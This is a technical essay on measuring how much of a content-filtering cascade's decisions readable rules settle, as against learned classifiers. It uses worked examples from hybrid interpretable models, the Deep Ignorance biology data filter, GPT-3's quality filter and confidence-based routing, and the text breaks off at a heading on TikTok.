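For this test, a reviewer can treat the cascade as a Boolean function whose inputs are the stages' yes-or-no verdicts on a document and whose output is whether the cascade removes it. The reviewer works out the verdicts of the hand-written rules, then tries every combination of learned verdicts, of which there are eight for three learned stages. If the outcome never changes, the rules alone settle the decision. None of this requires running the models, so a team could count the settled decisions in a corpus before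 training any classifiers.

The same method works with more than two outcomes. In the toxicity cascade, "you people are vermin" is open, because the model's score could lead to removal, retention or human review. A one-word comment that isn't on the blocklist is settled, because the cascade keeps it without calling the model. Human reviewers count as learned stages here.

The test has an exact counterpart in work on bias. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define a sufficient reason for a decision as a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The two sufficient reasons for her admission are her grades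 plus her exam result, and her grades plus her hometown. Bob has good grades and comes from a rich hometown but did not pass the exam, so his sufficient reasons are his grades plus his sex, and his grades plus his hometown.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features (here, sex and hometown) could reverse it. Bob's admission is biased, but Lisa's is not, because her grades and exam are enough for admission. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

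Their theorem describes the settled-by-rules test if we replace "protected feature" with "learned verdict". The rules settle a decision exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons consists only of readable verdicts. If there is such a reason, no learned verdict can overturn the decision. Conversely, if no learned verdict can change the outcome, the readable verdicts together guarantee it. Dropping the unneeded ones leaves a sufficient reason that contains no learned verdicts.

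The test can be too cautious if some combinations of verdicts never occur. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) addresses this problem for classifiers in general. In a cascade built up from kludges, one stage might pass on only documents that score below 0.20, and the next might remove only those that score 0.95 or more on the same model. No document can meet both conditions, so the second stage never removes anything. A reviewer who treated the two comparisons as independent would call the outcome open, so reviewers should try only combinations that a single score can produce.

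### One blocklist, one classifier and 1,000 documents

How the code combines the stages' outputs can matter more than the stages themselves. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, a blocklist flags 80, a classifier would flag 50, and 40 would get both flags. The code would remove 40 documents if it required both flags ("and"), or 90 if either flag were enough ("or").

| Blocklist flag | Classifier flag | Documents | Outcome with "and" | Outcome with "or" |
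|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | Removed, open | Removed, settled |
| Yes | No | 40 | Kept, open | Removed, settled |
| No | Yes | 10 | Kept, settled | Removed, open |
| No | No | 910 | Kept, settled | Kept, open |

With "and", the cascade removes 40 documents. The rules settle 920 outcomes, all of them retentions, because a document without a blocklist flag is kept regardless of what the classifier returns. With "or", the cascade removes 90 documents and the rules settle only 80 outcomes, all of them removals. Changing this one word of code lowers the share of outcomes settled by the rules from 92% to 8%, even though both stages give the same verdicts as before. Running the classifier before the blocklist would not change either figure.

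A high share may not help everyone. The 92% would not help somebody who handles complaints about wrongful removals, because all 40 removals in that version depend on the classifier. With "or", the same person could explain 80 of the 90 removals by pointing to a listed word. However, all 910 retentions would depend on the classifier, which is a problem for anyone investigating why harmful documents got through.

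A faulty classifier could also affect more documents with "or" than with "and". If it flagged every document, the cascade would remove 80 with "and" and all 1,000 with "or". If it flagged none, the cascade would remove none with "and" and 80 with "or".

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a real cascade of the "and" type to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A document with at least two terms from a blocklist goes to a fine-tuned transformer, which removes it if the score exceeds a threshold. In the data for the last phase of training, the blocklist cleared 90.64% of the documents, so the rules alone determined that these were kept. The classifier removed 4.96% of all the documents and approved the remaining 4.4% or so.

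Another version had no classifier, so the blocklist removed all 9.36% of documents that it flagged. Every decision in that version came from the rules, but it removed nearly twice as many documents as the version with the classifier.

### The case for calling the whole cascade opaque

On a strict view, a learned stage that can change even one outcome makes the whole cascade opaque, even if rules settle most decisions. Darwiche and Hirth apply the same standard to bias, calling a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that even an unbiased decision can prove a classifier is biased, if some but not all of the decision's sufficient reasons contain protected features. When the cascade combines its flags with "or", the 40 documents that have both flags are similar cases. The blocklist flag is enough to remove them, but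 so is the classifier flag, so the classifier alone must decide the outcome for some possible document without a blocklist flag.

The main argument for the strict view is that nobody can state what the whole cascade does. A reviewer of the "and" version can say that it removes documents with a listed word that the classifier also flags, but that description doesn't specify which documents the classifier flags. Creel's objection to judging a system by its easy paths also applies, because a reviewer might fully understand 920 outcomes and still not know how the cascade chooses which documents to remove.

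The strict view is also right that the settled share depends on the inputs. The 92% describes one set of 1,000 documents. If the blocklist flagged 400 documents in the next batch of 1,000, the settled share would fall to 60% without any change to the code. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) makes a related point about models that send some inputs to an interpretable part and the rest to a black box. Nobody knows the input distribution, so the interpretable part's share can only be estimated from a sample. In O'Brien and colleagues' two collections of training data, the share that the blocklist cleared differed by less than one percentage point, but both collections were for the same model. People trying to get past a filter can cause much larger shifts. With "or", spammers who learn which words are on the blocklist will avoid them, and the classifier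 then has to catch more of the spam.

The argument is especially strong for web corpora. A page normally gets into one only if it passes the language filter and all the other filters, so any stage can remove it, as in the "or" version but with more stages. The rules can be enough to remove a page but never enough to keep it, so every page in such a corpus is there partly because a learned stage let it through.

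### Replies to the strict view

The strict view puts very different cascades in one category. A cascade that runs a classifier on one document in ten thousand gets the same label as one that sends every document to a transformer. A team could change "or" to "and", or remove four of its five classifiers, and the label would stay the same. The label therefore doesn't help anyone choose between designs or decide which of two pipelines needs closer testing.

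The strict view also counts nearly every web corpus as opaque. C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and FLUX all use trained language identifiers, and any single-language corpus needs some way to recognise its language. Human moderators fail the working test too, so a platform where people check every post without any model would also be opaque. A defender of the strict view can consistently accept these conclusions, but reviewers would then need another word for pipelines in which learned stages have an unusually large influence.

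The claim about retained pages is correct but less alarming than it sounds, because the settled-by-rules test covers every result a learned stage could return, however unlikely. For example, an 800-word English news article counts as open because the language identifier might give it a low score, even though a reviewer has good reason not to expect one. The loss of long pages in *RefinedGAW* shows that such expectations are not always reliable.

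Some statements about a cascade remain true when the inputs change, even if someone writes them to defeat the filter. If the cascade combines its verdicts with "and", it never removes a document without a listed word. If it uses "or", it never keeps a document that has one. A reviewer can confirm either statement by reading the blocklist and the line that combines the verdicts, provided that the blocklist checks the original text. The reviewer can therefore describe part of the cascade's function exactly, although nobody can describe all of it.

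Under the strict view, a reviewer still can't call a cascade readable just because the rules settle most decisions in a sample, and must say which data any reported share comes from. The reviewer also can't guarantee outcomes that the learned stage controls. If the stages are joined by "and", a team can promise to keep every page without a listed word, but can't promise to remove any particular page. If they are joined by "or", it can promise to remove every page with a listed word, but can't promise to keep any particular page. If a use requires an exact prediction for every item, a cascade is unsuitable if it has even one learned stage that can change an outcome, no matter how few items that stage affects.

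## Measuring how much of a cascade is opaque

Some decisions that nobody could have predicted from the code are acceptable in many uses, but a reviewer of the cascade needs to know how many there are and which outcomes they affect. Researchers already have a measure for hybrid interpretable models, which are similar to filtering cascades and combine a few readable rules with a black box (here, a model whose calculations people can't follow).

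### Transparency as a share of the inputs

Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, describes a hybrid model that checks every input against a set of rules first. If a rule applies, it gives the prediction and the black box doesn't run. Otherwise the black box makes the prediction. Wang defines the model's transparency as the percentage of the data that gets its prediction from the rules, so a model made only of rules has a transparency of 100% and a black box by itself has 0%.

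One of Wang's examples closely resembles a content filter. It sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative:

```
any word on the positive list    -> positive
any word on the negative list    -> negative
otherwise                        -> neural network decides
```

"Friendly" is on the first list and "bland" is on the second, so a review that praises friendly staff and complains about bland food counts as positive. Someone reading the lists can see this. The lists handle 43% of the reviews, so the model's transparency is 43%.

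Ferry and colleagues give the general formula. A hybrid model consists of a simple model *s*, a complex model *c* and a gating region Ω, which is the set of inputs that go to the simple model:

hybrid(*x*) = *s*(*x*) if *x* is in Ω, and *c*(*x*) otherwise

transparency = the probability that *x* is in Ω

A team estimates this probability by counting how many items in a sample fall in Ω.

The gate can also be a linear model instead of a list of rules. In one hybrid from *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), a linear model adds up word weights to predict whether other users will find a review of a doctor useful. It predicts "useful" if the total is above 0.82 and "not useful" if it is below 0.16, and sends totals in between to the black box. The toxicity cascade uses two score limits in the same way, but here a person can check the score. To keep it checkable, Wang and Lin gave weights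 to at most 80 words. They describe another linear model, with 303 weights, as practically a black box. A transparency figure therefore depends on what the researchers accept as interpretable, which is worth checking first.

### Training the rules before or after the black box

Ferry and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a hybrid. In the Post-Black-Box order, developers train the black box on all the data and then look for rules that can replace it on part of the data. Wang does this by searching for the rules that minimise

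error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × transparency

A larger θ₁ produces fewer rules, and a larger θ₂ sends more of the data to the rules. Since the search has the black box's predictions, it can also find rules that correct some of the black box's mistakes.

However, developers control transparency only indirectly. The search is partly random, and when Ferry and colleagues repeated it with different settings on census data, transparency jumped from 0 to about 50% around one value of θ₂. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative from 2020, a list of rules that developers can cut off at any point, leaving the remaining cases to the black box. This gives them several hybrids to choose from, but not always one with the transparency they want. In Ferry and colleagues' tests on criminal records, a user who wanted at least 50%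 transparency had to accept about 75% in half of the runs. Their own algorithm, HybridCORELS, takes the minimum transparency as a fixed requirement and finds the best rule list that meets it. Its rules covered nearly the same share of new data as of training data.

In the Pre-Black-Box order, developers train the rules first and then train the black box with extra weight on the examples the rules leave over. At a moderate setting, a mistake on one of these examples counts 2.72 times as much as a mistake on any other. This specialisation improved the black box's accuracy on its own part of the data by up to 2.27 percentage points. However, the rules can no longer correct the black box, and too much specialisation can make it overfit a small set of leftover examples.

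### How much accuracy the rules give up

If rules always predicted worse than the black box, every gain in transparency would reduce accuracy. In practice, the loss depends heavily on the task:

| Prediction task | Source | Accuracy of the black box alone | Transparency of the hybrid | Accuracy of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency, from a survey | Wang and Lin | 90.4% | 80.0% | 90.6% |
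| Income above $50,000, from a census | Wang and Lin | 85.6% | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Positive or negative Yelp review | Wang | 76% | 43% | No loss |
| Failure of a medical fundraising campaign | Wang | 96% | 82% | 77% |

The loss in the last row is large because Wang wanted early predictions and so limited the rules to what was known when a campaign started, while the black box also used data from the campaign's first week.

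Wang also measured how much data the rules could take over without any loss of accuracy. The share was 89–91% for credit card defaults, depending on the black box, but only 10–26% for the readmission of diabetes patients. None of the models had more than five rules. On the delinquency survey, accuracy stayed almost flat up to a transparency of about 70% and then fell quickly. But when Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon or whether the police would frisk someone they had stopped, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

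Ferry and colleagues reached a transparency of about 70% without losing accuracy on two census tasks. When they predicted reoffending from criminal records, some hybrids were more accurate than the black box alone. One of these used three rules to handle 42.7% of cases and was right 68.1% of the time overall. Ferry and colleagues chose their models on separate data before testing them, whereas Wang used the test data itself to judge whether accuracy had dropped, which probably makes Wang's shares slightly too high.

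Most of these results come from tables with about a hundred columns or fewer, such as age or number of previous offences. The Yelp lists, which work on text, covered under half of the reviews. A team that filters documents shouldn't assume that a few rules can take over 70% of the work without losing accuracy.

### Hybrids that behave alike but differ in transparency

Ferry and colleagues point out that hybrids can give the same prediction for every input and still have different gating regions, and they illustrate this with four such models. This is possible because either component can handle an input on which the two agree.

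The same can happen in the toxicity cascade, which keeps comments of fewer than three words without calling the model. Suppose the model would score every such comment at 0.20 or less, which also means "keep". If the team deleted the word-count rule, no verdict would change, but the model would handle the short comments and transparency would fall. Transparency describes which component does which work, not how the system behaves, so a reviewer can't conclude from a higher transparency that a filter makes different decisions, let alone better ones.

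A team could raise its figure by adding rules that repeat what the model already does. This can be a legitimate improvement, because the rules protect some outcomes from changes in the model. If the team retrains the model and the new version tends to reject short comments, a rule that keeps them will still apply. A reviewer can therefore promise those outcomes to a user.

The choice between equally good regions also affects who receives a readable decision. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that hybrid models can assign some individuals to the black box arbitrarily. On real datasets, the rules sometimes covered most of one demographic group while the black box handled most of another. A model with an overall transparency of 80% could therefore still give most people in one group opaque decisions.

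### The blocklist and classifier in Deep Ignorance

The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for *Deep Ignorance* has the same form as a hybrid model, with the blocklist as the gate and the classifier as the black box.

Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote the list. The team gave it 15,231 research papers that experts had selected as close to dangerous knowledge, and asked it to extract scientific keywords from each that were unlikely to appear in general text. The model then checked whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the selected papers rather than in ordinary biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms.

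The team tested the list by measuring recall (the share of targeted documents that it flags) and precision (the share of flagged documents that are targets). The first test set contained papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Recall was 98.02% and precision 58.28%, so about four in ten flagged documents were harmless. The second set added 7,664 web documents that Llama had labelled. Recall was then 98.21% and precision 44.02%.

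The team took the added documents from those that the blocklist had already escalated, so the list was bound to flag them. If it flags all 7,664, recall rises to 98.21% and precision falls to 44.02%, as reported. The second recall figure is therefore not evidence that the list also catches nearly all dangerous web pages. The 98% applies to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. Nobody measured how many dangerous web pages contain fewer than two listed terms. A reviewer can predict that the filter will keep such a page, but can't tell from these tests how often that is a mistake.

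The classifier is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a transformer. Its 198,184 training documents included web pages that the blocklist had escalated, so it partly specialised in what the rules left over, much as in the Pre-Black-Box order. It splits long documents into chunks and flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The team set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removes a document even if its highest-scoring chunk gets only 0.02.

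### The choice of denominator

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two phases. Pretraining used about 410 million web documents. The shorter second phase, called annealing, used 89 million documents with a larger proportion of scientific text. The blocklist cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents.

For the annealing data, the published numbers are enough to work out what the rules settled:

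| Version of the filter | Documents kept | Documents removed | All outcomes settled by rules | Retentions settled by rules | Removals settled by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 95.04% | 4.96% | 90.64% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 97.98% | 2.02% | 90.64% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Blocklist alone | 90.64% | 9.36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the version in the first row, a reviewer could truthfully report the share of decisions made by rules as 91%, 95% or 0%, depending on which documents are counted. The rules settle the outcome for 91% of all documents, and the blocklist cleared 95% of the documents that were kept (90.64 divided by 95.04). The rules decide 0% of removals, because a document leaves the training data only if the classifier flags it.

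The first figure can also stay the same when the filter changes considerably. Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 would return about 2.6 million documents to the annealing data, but the rules would still determine 90.64% of outcomes. Only the counts of removed and retained documents show the difference.

Another denominator is the finished dataset. To keep the share of scientific text roughly constant, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had escalated and the classifier had approved. If the replacement was one for one, documents that the blocklist cleared make up about 90.6% of the final annealing data, not 95.4%.

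O'Brien and colleagues report results only by document, and counting tokens instead could change the result again. Web pages make up 23% of the annealing documents but half of the tokens, while one collection of short instruction examples supplies 32% of the documents and 17% of the tokens. A long document is more likely to contain two listed terms, so the blocklist probably clears a smaller share of tokens than of documents.

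Gowtham and colleagues report removals from their web corpus in both documents and tokens, and their pipeline shows that rules alone can settle some removals. It first compares each page's domain with a public blocklist and rejects any match before analysing the page's content, so no learned stage can reverse the rejection. In a test on 10,000 Common Crawl files, this step removed 12,057 documents, containing 0.26% of all tokens.

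The average can also be misleading for some kinds of document. In O'Brien and colleagues' first test set, most of the harmless documents were ordinary biology papers or rewritten versions of them. The reported recall and precision imply that the blocklist flagged about 53% of these harmless documents, compared with 9.36% of the whole annealing collection. The rules may therefore settle only about half of the outcomes for ordinary biology papers, which is a more useful figure for a publisher of biology journals than the overall 90.64%.

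### What dropping the classifier cost

To find out what using the blocklist alone would cost, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on every combination of the two filters and the two phases:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Score on biology proxy questions | Average of general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.38% | 57.88% |
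| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 30.97% | 56.22% |

The proxy questions cover biological facts that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. Lower scores are better, and guessing would give about 25%. The general benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and reading, and higher scores are better.

Filtering reduced proxy knowledge by about nine or ten points in all four versions. The version that used the blocklist alone in both phases had the lowest proxy score, 0.6 points below the version that used the classifier in both. On the general benchmarks, the blocklist-only version scored 1.8 points lower than the classifier version and 0.5 points lower than the unfiltered model.

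More than half of the 1.8-point gap comes from LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The version with the classifier scored 51.81%, the blocklist version 47.29%, and the unfiltered model, which had seen all the biology, 47.08%. Keeping more biology papers therefore doesn't explain the gap very well. Some of the gap may be chance, because there is only one result for each combination and no measure of how much repeated training runs differ.

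On these results, a team that needed to give a reason for every removal could drop the classifier and lose little. It would also save some compute, although the most compute-intensive version of the two-stage filter added only 0.83% to training compute. The case for dropping it is weaker for a model meant for biologists, because the blocklist's low precision means that many of the extra documents it removes are harmless biology, and an average of general benchmarks may barely reflect their loss. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that every combination has its strengths, depending on how much general knowledge a developer will give up to suppress the target.

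### Running the classifier first

In the hybrid models above, the rules always run before the black box, but filtering pipelines don't always follow this order. A team might score every document with its classifier first so that it can try several thresholds later. The published measure needs some adaptation for that order.

The closest equivalent to Wang's transparency for a cascade is the handled-by-rules share, the share of items whose final verdict comes from a readable stage. The two are equal when readable rules run first and the black box handles the remaining items. The settled-by-rules share instead counts items whose outcome is settled by the rules, whichever stage issues the verdict.

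The earlier set of 1,000 documents shows how far the two can diverge. The blocklist flags 80 of them, the classifier flags 50, and 40 get both flags. In the first case, the code removes a document only if both stages flag it. If the blocklist runs first, it clears 920 documents and passes on 80, so rules handle 92% of the documents. If the classifier runs first, it clears 950 and passes 50 to the blocklist, so rules handle 5%. The cascade removes the same 40 documents in either order.

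| Flags needed for removal | Stage that runs first | Documents removed | Handled by rules | Settled by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Blocklist | 40 | 92% | 92% |
| Both | Classifier | 40 | 5% | 92% |
| Either one | Blocklist | 90 | 8% | 8% |
| Either one | Classifier | 90 | 95% | 8% |

The share settled by rules stays at 92% when the order changes. Someone who judged the second version by the 5% figure would wrongly conclude that the new order made almost the whole filter opaque.

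The error can also go the other way, as the last row shows. If either flag is enough for removal and the classifier runs first, the classifier removes 50 documents and passes 950 to the blocklist, so rules issue the final verdict on 95% of the documents. But the cascade keeps 910 of those 950 only because the classifier did not flag them. A team could therefore make its pipeline look more transparent by running the blocklist last.

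Many web pipelines resemble the last row, because a hand-written rule may be the last stage to examine a page. Crediting that rule with the page's survival makes the pipeline look almost entirely readable, even though the language filter could have removed any of the surviving pages.

Many teams publish removal counts for each stage, but these have a related problem. They can understate how many of the removed pages the rules would have removed on their own. If a learned language filter removes a 30-word page before the rule against short pages runs, the page appears in the language filter's count, even though the rule would have removed it anyway. Gowtham and colleagues' count for their domain blocklist doesn't have this problem, because no learned stage runs before the blocklist.

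When the rules run first, the share of items handled by rules is still useful for estimating computing costs, because those items never reach the model.

### What a team should report

A single percentage is not enough for a reviewer. A useful report would include:

- the number of items with each outcome, and how many of those outcomes the rules settle
- the dataset, its date and the versions of the lists and models
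- the unit of counting, with both documents and tokens for training data
- the order of the stages, if the report also gives the handled-by-rules share
- separate figures for any group of items that the filter is likely to treat differently, such as biology papers or posts in one language

Production logs may not have enough information for the first item. When the classifier runs first and removal needs both flags, the blocklist examines only 50 of the 1,000 documents, so the logs don't show that it would have cleared 910 of the others. The team has to run all the readable stages on every item it counts, including items that a learned stage has already settled. Rules usually take little compute, and a sample is often enough. With a random sample of 10,000 documents, the estimate would normally be within about 0.6 percentage points of a true share of 90.64%.

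Rare outcomes should be sampled separately. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the annealing data would include only about 500 removed documents, and far fewer from any one field or language. A team that expects questions about removals should sample directly from the removed documents.

Wang's transparency has a published definition that several research groups use for hybrid models, but the settled-by-rules share is only a proposal. A team that reports this share should therefore print its definition next to the number and list the stages it counts as learned, including any human reviewers. Otherwise, readers might mistake a settled share of 92% for Wang's transparency, which could be 5% in the same cascade.

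## Classifying the routing decisions between stages

How many outcomes the rules settle depends partly on the lines of code that send items from one stage to the next. A line such as "if the score is above 0.9, escalate" shouldn't count as a rule, even though a person wrote it. A reviewer can read the line but can't see how the classifier arrives at the score, and so can't tell which comments will be escalated.

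Reviewers should classify a routing decision by the information it uses, not by the form of the code. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of systems that choose between language models, treats what information a router uses and how it computes the decision as separate dimensions. A threshold needs no training and is about the simplest computation possible, but the number it compares may be a large model's confidence in its own answer.

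The hand-written line still shows where an item can go and what the team intended, for example that people should see the doubtful cases. A reviewer can also spot an inequality that points the wrong way. In the toxicity cascade, the reviewer can confirm that the code after the model call never automatically removes one comment while keeping another with a higher score.

### Six lines of code that are equally easy to read

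An invented moderation system might contain all six kinds of routing decision:

```
if words < 3: keep                            readable feature
if score > 0.9: escalate                      learned score
next_stage = router_model(comment)            trained router
if random() < 0.01: escalate                  random draw
if no answer after 200 ms: keep               load, budget or timeout
if moderator presses "pass on": escalate      a person's choice
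```

A word count is a readable feature, so the reviewer can work out what the line about short comments does with any comment. Readable features can be more elaborate. Dolma's quality filter removes pages whose median word length is under 3 or over 10 letters, or that have more than one symbol for every ten words. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, uses a relaxed version of this filter. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish language model, describes a pipeline that verifies a checksum, which a reviewer can do on paper, before it masks a number as a national ID. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* is also a router that uses a readable feature.

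A reviewer who reads a threshold on a learned score can see the limit and the destinations, but not which items will cross the limit or how many. The limit also means little by itself. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that rescaling a router's scores and adjusting the threshold to match can leave every decision unchanged. If a team halved all the scores and changed the threshold from 0.9 to 0.45, the code would look much less strict but make the same decisions. A learned score can also affect how the remaining items are used. Godey and colleagues used their quality score both to filter documents and to weight the remaining ones in training.

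A trained router is a model whose purpose is to pick the next stage. RouteLLM, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, estimates the probability that an expensive language model would answer a query better than a cheap one. It learned this largely from people's votes between pairs of answers. Its code shows little beyond which models the router can choose between. IRT-Router, also in the survey, is easier to interpret because it estimates two quantities with plain meanings, the difficulty of a query and the ability of each model. However, a reviewer would still have to run a model to get the difficulty of a particular query.

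The line with the random draw gives every comment the same 1% chance of reaching a person, so a million comments will produce about 10,000 escalations. The reviewer can't predict which ones, and a spammer can't write a comment that avoids the draw. But the line uses no model, and anyone can repeat the draw if the team saves the seed (the random number generator's starting value). This makes it a borderline case, like the duplicate filter that keeps one random page from each group.

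Whether a check times out depends on how busy the system is, but the code shows what happens to a comment when it does. Reviewers should look closely at that default, because failures can be common. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) sent many requests at once to GLiNER2, an existing model that finds names and other details in text. With one runtime (the software that executes a model), 12.95% of the requests failed or timed out, while none did with two others. At that 12.95% rate, a cascade that kept every comment whose check failed would leave about one comment in eight unchecked.

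When a router has a budget, a query's route can depend on what other people asked earlier. PORT, also in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, sets its routing weights from the first part of the query stream and then works within a token limit for each model. To explain one of its decisions, a reviewer needs the run's logs as well as the code.

When a moderator decides whether to pass a comment on, the code shows only that the option exists and who gets the comment next. A reviewer can't predict the decision, but can ask the moderator for the reason, or read it if the platform records reasons. Some people make their decisions before the system runs, by choosing examples for it to use. A reviewer can inspect those examples, but a model may still determine which items resemble them.

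### GPT-3's random filter

Real routers often combine several of these kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on pages from Common Crawl, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, prints the condition for keeping a page:

```
np.random.pareto(α) > 1 - document_score        with α = 9
```

The score comes from a linear classifier trained to distinguish curated text, such as Wikipedia and a collection of books, from unfiltered Common Crawl. The left side is a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones are rare. The higher a page scores, the smaller the number the draw has to exceed.

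The function in the code returns a number above *x* with probability 1/(1 + *x*)^α. Putting 1 − score in place of *x* gives

probability of keeping the page = 1/(2 − score)⁹

| Score | Probability of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.2% |

A reviewer can convert any page's score into its probability of being kept, without running a model. Even the lowest-scoring page has a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, whereas a fixed threshold would always reject it. The team wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some that were unlike the classifier's examples.

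The reviewer can't get the score from the code, so the decision is opaque. Saving the seed would make the draw repeatable, but the decision would still be opaque. The reviewer also can't calculate what share of the crawl will survive. With α = 9, that share could be anything from 0.2%, if every page scored 0, to 100%, if every page scored 1.

Later teams had to measure how much data the GPT-3 team's condition kept. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte corpus, used the same condition with its own classifier. The condition kept 58.9% of the data with α = 1, 23.9% with α = 3 and 6.0% with α = 9, and the team chose 3 because it left the amount of text they needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the share that the GPT-3 team discarded with α = 9 at about 98.7%, which leaves around 1.3%. The GPT-3 team also removed near-duplicates, which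 may explain part of the difference between 6.0% and 1.3%. They chose 9 to match the distribution of their classifier's scores on one of the curated collections, so even this number in the code depends on the learned classifier.

The same routing condition can follow a good classifier or a bad one. *Data-Juicer* (2023), which describes a system for processing training data, reuses GPT-3's condition with a rebuilt version of GPT-3's classifier. The rebuilt classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.5%. A similar classifier for program code reached only 61.6% and missed almost half of the documents it should have recognised. If a team put GPT-3's condition after each classifier, a reviewer would see two identical routing decisions.

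The published line doesn't show what GPT-3's filter favours, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the classifier from its description in the GPT-3 paper. The study trained it on 240 million words of curated text and the same number from Common Crawl, then ran it on articles from US school newspapers.

### Escalation by confidence

In many cascades, an item moves on to a stronger model or a person when the current model is unsure. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analysed this design in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* A team that uses it would go through these steps:

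1. The light model gives each possible label a probability, and the router takes the highest one as the model's confidence. If "you people are vermin" gets 0.71 for toxic and 0.29 for harmless, the confidence is 0.71.
2. The team checks calibration, which means comparing the model's probabilities with how often it is right. If the model is calibrated, about 90 out of 100 comments with a confidence of 0.90 have the correct label.
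3. The router compares the confidence with a threshold. If the confidence is higher, the cascade accepts the label and stops. Otherwise the next model handles the comment, and the last model in the chain decides however unsure it is.
4. The team counts how many comments fall below the threshold. By repeating this for many thresholds, it can plot accuracy against the share escalated and choose a point it can afford.

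The threshold comparison is usually the only one of these steps that a reviewer can follow completely in the repository. The model produces the confidence score, and both its calibration and the share of cases escalated depend on data.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful routing. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 90% of requests and an expensive one that is right on 99%. The router can't distinguish one request from another, so it predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model every time. These predictions are perfectly calibrated. But to reach an average of 98%, the system must send the expensive model a share φ of the requests such that

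0.90 × (1 − φ) + 0.99 × φ = 0.98

which gives φ = 88.9%. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much, routing then saves only about a tenth of the cost. The router also needs discrimination, the ability to tell which requests the cheap model will get right.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Confidence describes only the current model, but whether escalation helps also depends on the next one. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best possible router escalates an item exactly when

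P(next model is right) − P(current model is right) > cost of escalating

with the cost expressed in the same units as accuracy. Suppose the cost is 0.05. On one comment the current model has a 60% chance of being right and the next model 62%, so the gain of 0.02 isn't worth the cost. On another the chances are 80% and 99%, and the router should escalate. A router that escalates everything with a confidence below 0.70 would get both comments wrong, even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

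A threshold on confidence is the best rule when the next stage is always right. The gain from escalating is then 1 minus the current model's chance of being right, so the router should escalate whenever that chance is below 1 − cost. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper about classifiers that may decline to answer. With a cost of 0.05, the threshold is 0.95. A threshold is also enough if the next stage makes mistakes but is equally reliable on every item.

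Platforms that escalate to people can't assume that reviewers are equally accurate on all content. A moderator may judge insults in their own language almost perfectly and do little better than chance on slang from another country. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the same problem with images. Their first model could recognise all the classes in a large image collection, while the second was trained on every training picture of dogs but only a small fraction of the others. When that fraction was 4% or 2%, routing by the first model's confidence alone did clearly worse than routing that also considered the second model's confidence, because it sent the second model too many pictures of things other than dogs. When both models were trained on all the pictures, the two methods performed almost equally well.

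Routing by confidence also worked badly when some training labels were random. The first model was unsure about the affected classes, so the router escalated those images to a second model that could do no better. Moderation may have a similar problem with comments that human labellers disagreed about. In a third test, some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test data. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but confidence alone didn't identify images from those classes well.

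Jitkrittum and colleagues improved the routing by training a small network to predict, from the first model's output, where the second would do better. This helped in all three situations, although in one dog experiment a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units fitted its training data too closely and failed on new images. Their tests covered only images, so the size of the gains may not carry over to text. Using this network also makes the code harder to review, because a trained model replaces a threshold that anyone can read.

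### TikTok's router for videos

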